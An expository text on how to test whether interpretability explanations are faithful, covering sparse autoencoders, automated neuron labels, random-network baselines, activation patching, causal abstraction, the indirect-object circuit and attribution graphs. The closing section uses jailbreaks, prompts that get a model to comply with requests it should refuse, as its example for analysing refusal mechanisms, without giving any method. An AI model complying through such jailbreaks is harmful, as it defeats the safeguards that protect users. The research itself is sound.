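Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 800, and 300 pixels are in both sets. The union is 1,000 + 800 − 300 = 1,500, so the score for "lamp" is 300 / 1,500 = 0.20. Suppose tables cover 5,000 pixels, including 500 that the unit marks. The union is 5,500, so the score for "table" is 500 / 5,500 = 0.09. The unit gets the name "lamp" even though more of its marked pixels fall on tables, because the 4,500 table pixels it does not mark lower the score for "table".

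Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its best score was above 0.04. This is a low bar, since a unit and a concept that each cover 1,000 pixels need to overlap by only 77. There is some reason for leniency, because a unit that marks so little of each image cannot cover something as common as sky. If sky filled 10% of the pixels, a unit that marked only sky would still score only about 0.05. Other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

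To check the names, raters viewed 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of a network that classifies scenes, they accepted 71% of the automatic names for the units they considered interpretable, compared with 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82% respectively, partly because the available labels included few words for simple visual patterns. The raters saw only the highlighted images, so their answers show when a unit is active but not how the network uses it.

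Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual units are special or whether any direction in activation space would be just as easy to name. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that last layer, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This is good evidence that the network had learned to align its units with concepts that people recognise. But the rotation loses no information, and a network whose next layer undoes it gives the same output for every image, so two networks can behave identically even though one has far more units that people can name.

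Several names can also fit the same unit. For one unit, the automatic name was "crosswalk" and the human name was "horizontal lines". These are different claims about what the unit detects, but they would be hard to tell apart in most street scenes.

### One neuron with several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found how much a neuron's name can depend on the choice of inputs. They gave BERT a large set of sentences and read the ones that most activated neuron (or unit) 221 in its final layer. These sentences seemed to share a simple concept. With a different set of sentences, the same neuron seemed to encode something else, and a third set suggested a third meaning. According to *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), the meanings were unrelated.

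Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for sentences about sport, 2 for sentences that contain a date, and close to 0 otherwise. The sentences that activate it most will all contain dates if they come from a history book that never mentions sport, but will all be about sport if they come from a newspaper. A researcher who reads only the ten strongest examples from either source will get a clear but incomplete explanation of the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend distinguishing directions that match a concept within one dataset from those that match it in every dataset.

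### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, even within one dataset. A popular explanation, the *superposition hypothesis*, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space and using only a few features at a time. If this is right, researchers should find these directions first and name them instead of the neurons.

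A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to do this. Its encoder turns an activation a into a long list of non-negative numbers z, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation from a learned direction dⱼ for each number:

â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

where b is a learned constant. Training minimises the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them.

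Suppose an activation has two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), and the autoencoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly with 1.2 of the first and 1.6 of the second, for a sparsity penalty of 2.8. It can also do so with 2 of the third alone, for a penalty of 2, so training favours the third. Real autoencoders are much larger. One in the experiments below has 73,728 features for activations of 2,304 numbers.

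Šekrst and Geld point out that training on this objective would be just as successful if every feature direction were unreadable to people. Features are named afterwards, based on the inputs that activate them most, so the lesson of neuron 221 still applies.

A good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations of 100 numbers each by combining about 20 directions at a time from a known set of 3,200, with some directions used much more often than others. They trained four designs of autoencoder on these activations and measured the explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. All four designs reached about 0.71, but three found only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all among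 the most common, while the fourth found 43%. When every direction was equally common, the fourth design found 99.9% of them.

### Labels written by a language model

Nobody can read through the top examples for tens of thousands of features. Bills and colleagues (2023) automated the work for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. A newer model, GPT-4, sees passages of text along with a neuron's activations and writes a label. A second model sees only the label and new text, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token. If xᵢ is the real activation at token i and pᵢ is the prediction, the score is essentially the correlation between them:

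r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

where a bar over a letter marks the average. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and 0 means that they are no help.

A wrong label can score well if it describes something that usually accompanies the real trigger. Suppose a neuron is on only for the word "said", but its label is "the first word after a quotation". If 10,000 words from a novel contain 100 uses of "said" and 100 quotations, and "said" directly follows 90 of those quotations, the label's correlation with the neuron is 0.90. News articles often use "said" without quotation marks. If 10,000 words of news have the same counts but only 20 coincide, the correlation for the same neuron and label falls to 0.19. Šekrst and Geld report that Bills and colleagues acknowledged this weakness themselves.

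Even a label that identifies exactly what activates a unit, such as "lung shadow" for unit h1 in the X-ray network, describes only when the unit is active. Joshi and colleagues therefore classify automated labels as evidence of association, not of what a neuron or feature causes.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the labels from Bills and colleagues in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Their observational test takes a label to mean that the neuron is active on all text that refers to the concept and on no other text. This separates two kinds of error that a correlation combines. In the novel, the quotation label predicts activity at 10 words where the neuron is off and misses 10 where it is on. A tester can also write sentences in which "said" appears far from any quotation mark, instead of relying on finding them in existing text.

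In their intervention test, a label means that the model uses the concept through that neuron, so changing the neuron's activation should change what the model does with the concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates on the first test and "little to no causal efficacy" on the second.

The second result could have occurred even if GPT-4's labels were accurate, because changing one neuron will do little if the model spreads a concept over hundreds of them. Huang and colleagues also question whether single neurons are the best level of analysis and whether ordinary English is a good medium for such explanations. Still, someone who used those labels to predict the effect of changing a neuron would usually have been wrong.

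### Naming a neuron after its effect

Researchers can also name a component after its effect on the output. In a Transformer, a neuron with activation h adds h times a fixed list of numbers w to the activations that later layers take as input. Each token t in the vocabulary has its own list uₜ, which the model uses to score it as the next token. If later layers don't alter the neuron's contribution, it raises the score of token t by h(w · uₜ). Suppose w · uₜ is 0.5 for "lamp" and 0 for "table". When h is 4, the score of "lamp" rises by 2, which multiplies its probability relative to "table" by about 7.4. The neuron could reasonably be named "predicts *lamp*", regardless of which text activates it.

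*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next token. It suggests that they may avoid the BERT illusion, because a neuron that promotes a token should do so in any context. The texts that activated these neurons most strongly also came from at least two parts of a varied collection. The paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text. To study what activates these neurons, it also switched off attention heads it had associated with them. The probability of a neuron's token fell more on texts where the head had been active than on texts where it had not.

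An experimenter can test a name of this kind by changing the neuron and checking whether the computation changes as the name implies. The name can still mislead, because later layers may cancel or redirect what the neuron adds. This risk is smallest near the end of the network, where little computation remains. An early neuron may matter mostly through its influence on other neurons, in which case the tokens it promotes directly would be a poor guide to its role.

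### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

If a label score measures what a model has learned, it should be low for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary Pythia models and on versions with random weights. One version used Pythia's weights from before training. Others replaced the trained weights, either including or excluding the word embeddings, with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

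As a control, they also gave each token in the trained model a new random embedding every time it appeared. The word "cat" would then have a different embedding at each occurrence, so no feature could respond to it consistently.

A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. Heap and colleagues scored the labels with a test that takes less compute than predicting activations. In this test, a language model receives passages with some tokens marked and judges from the label whether the marks are in the right places. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues (2023) that label scores separated trained from random single-layer networks.

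The features were different, and many of those from random models responded to a single token. One was most active on "Stark" in the town name Starkville, the lighting company Stark Raving Solutions and the Marvel film character Tony Stark. These examples share only a string of letters, but the automatic label gave the feature a sophisticated-sounding meaning: nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

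Heap and colleagues measured the difference with entropy. Let pᵢ be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token i. The entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is 0 if the feature responds only to "Stark" and 3 if it responds equally to eight tokens. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and a good label score, as one would expect of an abstract concept that takes many forms. In random models, features that responded to a wider range of tokens usually had worse labels. Training had therefore made a difference that the average label score did not show. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders have found something of interest in a trained model, but they do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest there.

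Korznikov and colleagues made a similar check, but with trained language models and partly random autoencoders. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine the text that activates each feature. In a third, called "soft-frozen", the decoder's directions could move a little from their random starting points.

One test edits facts. Given "Paris is in France", the test copies some of the feature values for "Tokyo" into those for "Paris". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The table gives scores for this test and for reconstruction.

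| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

In Korznikov and colleagues' test of labels, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for full training and 0.50 for guessing. They conclude that such scores cannot show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

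Their case is weaker than the closest matches suggest, because the soft-frozen version is not very random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Up to 36% of a direction's squared length could therefore come from learning. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so that leaves room for substantial learning. The versions with fully fixed parts did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had a label score above 0.7.

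Still, random directions can edit facts, which should be impossible if success requires the model's own features. One likely reason is that the test trains a selector to choose which features to copy. With tens of thousands to choose from, the selector may be able to combine individually meaningless directions into a useful edit.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time identified locations in the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested thousands of locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance, as did the hidden unit that matched patients' record numbers.

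*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. It collects studies in which a method gave a plausible explanation of a network with random weights. The methods include saliency maps (as Adebayo and colleagues found), probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction. Some of these methods intervene on the network, while others only observe it.

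The paper also reports a small demonstration in which a BERT model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Many activation patterns passed the usual 5% significance threshold for correlation with whether the review was positive, and a probe also predicted sentiment better than chance. According to the paper, the correlations are the easy case, because the standard correction for multiple tests would remove them. The harder cases are explanations that clearly beat chance but do no better than they would on a random network.

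Its remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher first states which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The label "lung shadow" on unit h1 correctly describes when the unit is active but is misleading about how flipping h1 would change the output, so a score for the label means little until the researcher has said which of these questions was tested.

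The researcher then compares the result with an explicit alternative, such as the same network with random weights. Let T be the score of the explanation on the real network. The researcher applies the whole method again to B random networks and counts the number K that score at least as high. The p-value is

p = (1 + K) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If 3 out of 100 match it, p is 4/101, or about 0.040.

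Besides comparing against random weights, a researcher can randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels, use a checkpoint from early in training, or rotate the activations, as Bau and colleagues did in 2017. Each comparison rules out a different alternative explanation. For example, rotating the activations tests whether the individual units matter, but not whether training created the information they carry. Several of these checks take little compute even for large models, because they require no retraining.

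*Dead Salmons* applied the test to probes, using 100 random networks for each comparison. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT model predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. The usual comparison with guessing can therefore mislead, since it would have suggested that every layer had learned about sentiment and grammar.

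The paper also considers a deeper problem, that several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence equally well. Comparison with random networks does not solve this problem.

### What a random network preserves

The salmon analogy is imperfect because a random network receives its input and retains much of the information in it. The dead salmon could not see the photographs, so its brain contained no information about them.

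Heap and colleagues show why a sparse autoencoder can find correctly labelled features even after a layer with random weights. Suppose an input x combines a few features from a large set, so that x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros and the columns of D are the features' directions. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W produces Wx = (WD)z. The directions are now the columns of WD, but z is the same, so the same few features are active. If the word "trainers" has its own direction in the input, it will normally have one after the random layer too, and a sparse autoencoder can find it. The label "responds to *trainers*" is then correct, and it describes something the network preserved from its input.

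Two results support this reply. In the control, where words had no consistent embedding, the label scores fell almost to chance. *Dead Salmons* also trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activations for their names. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and probes applied after a full set of random layers still explained about 38%. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the final layer they scored well above the random ones.

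Besides preservation, the network's architecture could account for some of the structure that an autoencoder finds. In experiments with small artificial networks, Heap and colleagues found that random layers made even unstructured noise look as if it consisted of a few active features. They leave open how much preservation and architecture each contribute in a language model.

On this reply, many labels still hold as correspondences, but they no longer support the stronger claim people usually want to make, which is that the model learned the concept or computes it. If a label would score as well on a random network, its score cannot be evidence for that claim. *Dead Salmons* accepts that a layer that does no better than the random networks may still contain information about grammar, and proposes measuring how much the trained model adds to what random layers preserve.

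For some purposes the correspondence is enough. Someone looking for every passage about cyber security in a large archive can use a feature with that label as an index and check the results by reading them. *Dead Salmons* likewise exempts exploratory work, where a label is a suggestion about what to test next.

The comparison with random networks can also be too strict, because a trained model may rely heavily on information that it merely preserves. For instance, it must keep track of the word "trainers" to finish a sentence about running shoes, though a random network would preserve that word too. A feature for the word would add nothing beyond the random baseline but could still be essential to the model's answer. Researchers can test this by changing the feature in the trained model and checking whether the answer changes.

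## Interventions as a test of faithfulness, 2020 to 2026

An experimenter can easily change h1 or h2 in the invented X-ray network by flipping it, because each is always 0 or 1. An activation in a language model is a list of hundreds or thousands of decimals and has no obvious opposite. Erasing part of it, as amnesic probing does, can give later layers values unlike any they normally receive. From about 2020, researchers increasingly replaced an activation with one copied from the same model's run on a different input.

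### Activation patching

In *activation patching*, the experimenter runs the model on a *source* input and records its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on a *base* input, but overwrites the activation at one chosen site (a layer, a position in the text or a single attention head) with the recorded one. The later layers compute as usual from the altered activations, and the experimenter compares the output with that of an ordinary run on the base input.

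Suppose the base is an X-ray with a shadow but no scanner mark, and the source has a mark but no shadow. Copying h2 from source to base changes the output from 0 to 1, while copying h1 instead leaves it at 0. The two inputs have to differ in the property under study. If the source had no mark either, copying h2 would change nothing, and the experimenter would learn nothing about h2.

In a language model, the output is a raw score, or *logit*, for each token, which softmax turns into probabilities. Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and let L be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". For a source, use the same sentence with Mary as the giver, so that the right answer is "John". The effect of a patch is then

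effect = (L_base − L_patched) / (L_base − L_source)

If L is 3.5 on the base and −3.5 on the source, and copying one attention head's output lowers L to 1.4, the effect is 2.1/7, or 0.3. An effect of 1 means the patch alone produced the source's result. Effects at different sites need not add up to 1, because one site may work through another or duplicate it.

### Causal abstraction

A patch with a large effect shows that a site matters to the output, but not what the site stores. To test a claim about what it stores, researchers write the claim as a small algorithm and use it to predict the effect of each patch. A patch used in this way is an *interchange intervention*, and the theory behind it is *causal abstraction*.

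*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network computes (a + b) + c, storing a + b at a particular site. Let the base input be 1, 2, 3 and the source input 4, 5, 6. Replacing the base's a + b with the source's in the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is right, copying the site's activation from the source run into the base run must make the network output 12 too. The output would instead be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if the site stored only a, 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 if it stored the total, and 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 if the network didn't use the site.

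One success is not enough, however. A site that stored b + c would give 1 + 11, which is also 12, and a site that stored a + c would give 10 + 2. This happens because each source number is exactly 3 larger than its counterpart, so swapping any two of them adds 6. With 4, 5, 9 as the source, a + b still predicts 12, while the other two pairs predict 15. Researchers therefore repeat the test over many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*:

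IIA = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output) / (all swaps)

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that if the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and this measure reduces to ordinary accuracy, which is a weaker test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that is correct on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, and the four inputs make 16 ordered pairs of base and source, so there are 32 possible swaps. The network and the algorithm gave different outputs in six of them, which leaves an accuracy of 26/32, or 81.25%. The algorithm is therefore not an exact account of how the network reaches its correct answers.

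Before any of this, researchers need an *alignment map*, which specifies which units belong to each variable of the algorithm and how to translate their activations into that variable's values. Let τ be the map, and let N(x, i) be the state of the network when it runs on input x and the experimenter sets the site to i. Let H be the same for the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every x and every i that the map covers,

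τ(N(x, i)) = H(τ(x), τ(i))

That is, running the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and running the algorithm.

The map does not have to assign whole units to variables. Suppose the adding network has two hidden units, u = (a + b) + 3c and v = (a + b) − c, and outputs their average, which is a + b + c. On the base 1, 2, 3, the units are 12 and 0. On the source 4, 5, 6, they are 27 and 3. Replacing a + b in the base with its source value should give 9 + 3 = 12, but copying u alone gives 13.5 and copying v alone gives 7.5, so neither unit stores a + b. However, (u + 3v)/4 always equals a + b, and (u − v)/4 always equals c. If the experimenter takes the first quantity from the source and the second from the base, u becomes 18 and v becomes 6, and the output is 12. *Causal Abstraction* covers such cases by applying a reversible translation to the activations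 before drawing up the map. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) is about variables spread over many units in this way. But the wider the range of maps researchers allow, the more easily a wrong algorithm can pass the test.

Jacovi and Goldberg asked for a way to measure degrees of faithfulness, and interchange intervention accuracy is a serious candidate. *Inducing Causal Structure* says that an algorithm which exactly abstracts a network is a faithful interpretation of it, and cites Jacovi and Goldberg for the term "faithful". Perfect scores are rare in complex networks, but the paper holds that higher scores give researchers more justification for reasoning about the algorithm instead of the network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likewise describes anything below 100% as approximate abstraction.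 Researchers can't tell from a single percentage where the approximation fails, which is what a user of the algorithm most needs to know.

A hypothesis can score perfectly at a layer that has not yet computed the hypothesized value. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tested GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, on adding three numbers between 1 and 10. It compared five hypotheses about each layer: that the three numbers are still separate, that the model has added one of the three possible pairs, or that it has added all three. The last hypothesis had perfect accuracy at every layer, but this alone does not show that the total is ready at the first layer. The hypothesis only requires the swap to carry over the source's total, and a swap that carries over the three source numbers separately also does this, because later layers can still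 add them.

### The indirect-object circuit

In the adding network, the researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, started instead with a behaviour of GPT-2 small and used patching to discover how the model produces it. The behaviour is completing sentences like the one about Mary and John with the indirect object, "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the subject's name 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

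A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 attention heads do roughly this. They called the heads and their connections a *circuit*, meaning a part of the model responsible for one behaviour.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. An ordinary patch on a head mixes the head's direct effect with its effects through later heads, so they developed *path patching*, which changes only what the head sends along chosen paths and holds the other heads at their original values. The sentences they patched from used three unrelated names, which removed the information needed for the task. A few heads near the end of the model, which they called *name movers*, had a large direct effect on the output. On average, these heads gave 0.59 of their attention to the indirect object,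 and further tests showed that they copy almost any name they attend to. Four earlier heads, the *S-inhibition heads*, lower the name movers' attention to the subject, and heads before those detect that the subject's name has occurred twice.

The detecting heads could be passing on either the repeated name or the position where it first occurred. To test this, Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs of these heads from other sentences. When the source sentence altered the position, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. When the source had a different name in the same position, the drop was less than 8% as large. These heads therefore pass on mostly position information, which a label based on their attention, such as "detects the second John", would not have revealed.

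Wang and colleagues then scored the circuit by running it on its own. They replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three unrelated names. Setting these heads to zero had given noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on their average output. Let F(M) be the average logit difference for the whole model and F(C) the average for the circuit. Their first measure, which they call *faithfulness*, is

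|F(M) − F(C)|

The difference was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

Their second measure, *completeness*, tests whether the circuit has left anything out. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms and either is enough for the right answer. A circuit that includes only one of them will match the model perfectly. But if the experimenter removes that one from both, the circuit fails and the model carries on. For every set K of heads in the circuit, then, the difference

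|F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)|

should be small, where \ K means "with K removed".

GPT-2 small has backup components of this sort. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their role. They added eight of these *backup name movers* to the circuit. The completeness score then looked good when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst possible set to remove, they found differences between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original performance.

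*Minimality*, the third measure, tests whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. A head passes if removing it clearly changes the circuit's performance after some set of other heads has been removed. Every head passed, although for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The first measure, faithfulness, is the weakest of the three. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that omits the backup heads and another group of heads that lower the score of the right name. It scored 0.1 on faithfulness, where 0 is perfect, so it matched the model more closely than the full circuit did, but its incompleteness was much easier to show. The measure is also a difference between two averages, so errors in opposite directions on different sentences can cancel out.

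A prediction about new sentences provides better support. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two mentions of John. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned the subject instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. They admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

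The circuit also leaves out the model's MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons), which alternate with the attention layers and process each position in the text separately. Wang and colleagues left these layers running throughout. Removing every MLP layer after the first made the model unable to do the task, so the circuit's 26 heads cannot do it alone.

### Behavioural and explanatory faithfulness

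In Wang and colleagues' first measure, a circuit is faithful if its behaviour matches the model's. This is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg called fidelity than to a true account of the computation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish *behavioural faithfulness*, where an explanation produces the same outputs as the model, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where its steps match the model's internal mechanisms.

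They define the second property, explanatory faithfulness, over a set of data D. The explanation must be precise enough to run, so that it gives an intermediate state sᵢ for each layer i. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that each sᵢ closely matches the model's activation xᵢ on inputs from D. For example, a program that multiplies by four and one that doubles twice both output 12 when given 3, but only the second computes 6 as an intermediate value. The explanation "it doubles twice" is therefore behaviourally faithful to both programs but explanatorily faithful only to the second.

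Comparing activations improves on comparing outputs, but a match between activations is still only a correspondence. In the version of the X-ray example where the shadow and the mark agree in all 1,000 images, someone might propose that h1 copies the shadow, h2 copies the mark and the output copies h1. The intermediate states and outputs in this explanation match the network's on every image, yet the last step is false, as flipping h1 would reveal. Causal abstraction is stricter in that its condition also covers what happens after interventions, but more lenient in that it compares only the variables that the algorithm mentions. An explanation such as "the name movers copy the name that remains" does not describe most of the numbers in GPT-2 small's activations, and it would be unreasonable to expect it to.

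### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Wang and colleagues traced one task by hand through a small model. For larger models, researchers at Anthropic developed a partly automatic method that draws a graph of the computation behind a single answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

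The graph is not drawn from Haiku's own neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. It comes from a *replacement model*, in which a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, stands in for Haiku's MLP layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder works with a few active features at a time, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the output. In the cross-layer version, features at one layer can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones:

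ŷₗ = Σₖ Wₖₗ zₖ, for layers k from 1 to l

Here ŷₗ is the predicted output of MLP layer l, zₖ holds the features at layer k, most of them zero, and Wₖₗ is a learned table of weights. The version for Haiku has 30 million features.

In a smaller 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that a full replacement model chose the same next token as the original in about 50% of test cases, excluding easy tokens that the original predicted with at least 80% confidence. To study one prompt, they therefore build a *local* replacement model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains that a full replacement model substitutes the transcoder's predictions for every MLP output, while a local one adds back the transcoder's errors. The local model also keeps the attention weights that the original computed for that prompt.

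With these corrections, the local model reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly. The corrections guarantee this behavioural faithfulness, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a straight-line approximation of a curve, which matches the curve at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere.

The *attribution graph* shows how features in the local model affect one another and the answer. If a feature has activation z and its connection to a later feature has weight w, the arrow between them has strength z × w, and the later feature's input is the sum of the strengths of its incoming arrows. A full graph can have millions of arrows. The researchers keep the most influential parts and group features with similar meanings by hand.

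Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from similar sentences, or it might first identify the state and then recall its capital. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also contained a shortcut alongside this two-step path.

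Lindsey and colleagues treated such a graph as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

The experimenters then replaced Texas with California. They ran a prompt about Oakland to find features for California, then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones. The logic is the same as with the sum of three numbers. If Haiku computes capital(state(city)), putting the state from the Oakland prompt into the Dallas prompt should make it answer "Sacramento", and it did. This result is more informative than a general drop in performance because the hypothesis predicted a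 specific answer. Unlike in a strict interchange intervention, the experimenters chose how strongly to activate the new features, and some replacements that were not US states needed stronger activation.

Activating California features strongly enough might produce "Sacramento" whatever the model normally does. The suppression tests partly answer this objection, since they add nothing about any other state. A different case study has a more direct control. When Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Changing these features at the line break, the position the graph had identified, altered which word was likely to end the second line. The same change at other positions had no effect, so forcing a word into the model is evidently not enough by itself.

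### Why the original model has to give the answer

The graph, including its "Texas" features, directly describes the replacement model rather than Haiku. Šekrst and Geld compare this to biologists studying mice to learn about people, and they note that researchers often question the assumption of similarity but seldom test it. The Dallas experiment does test it, because Haiku itself gave the answer "Sacramento". If the replacement model had misrepresented Haiku's computation, the effects it predicted would probably not have appeared. Šekrst and Geld regard this kind of test as the best available standard, but say that it reduces the problem without removing it, because the features that the researchers manipulated still come from the transcoder.

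Lindsey and colleagues' interventions fix the model's activations up to a chosen layer. Any effect measured on features before that layer is certain to agree with the direct effects in the graph, so the agreement is not evidence that the graph is correct. The researchers therefore consider effects on the model's output the most important evidence.

The method has a mixed record beyond selected examples. Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time and compared the effects on later features with those the graphs implied. The rank correlation was 0.72, high enough to make the graphs useful for choosing experiments. They also made matching changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes in activation pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. In the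 case studies, they usually changed whole groups of features and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect, which is a coarse test of the graphs' far more detailed predictions. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as success cases.

A transcoder can also get a model's steps wrong while predicting its activations well. On a prompt that pairs cities with countries, a version with separate features for each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing one another in a chain. The cross-layer version merged the chain into features at the first layer. The resulting graph is simpler, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unfaithful if the original model really has the chain.

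Attribution graphs also take the attention weights as given. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph attributes the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt". A graph would leave the same gap in the indirect-object task, where GPT-2 small chooses Mary over John mainly through where its name-mover heads attend. Graphs of features therefore complement the older circuits of heads rather than replace them.

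### The causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues use the causal ladder to distinguish three kinds of claim that researchers base on such experiments. Their example is again refusal. Let h be a language model's activations at some layer, and let y be 1 if the model refuses a request and 0 if it complies. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets the model to comply with a request it should refuse.

| Kind of evidence | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
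|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one jailbreak that succeeded, what change would have made the model refuse? | In this run, that change would have caused a refusal | The same change will work on other prompts |

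Association compares p(y | h) with p(y). Intervention compares p(y) with p(y | do(h := h′)), where the experimenter sets the activations to h′. The counterfactual is the answer the model would have given to one particular prompt x₀ if its activations had been h′.

Average results don't show what would have happened in an individual case. If an intervention raises the number of refusals from 40 to 60 out of 100 prompts, it may have turned 20 compliant answers into refusals and left the rest unchanged, or it may have turned 40 compliant answers into refusals and 20 refusals into compliant answers. An engineer who wants to know whether the intervention would have stopped a particular jailbreak needs the result for that prompt.

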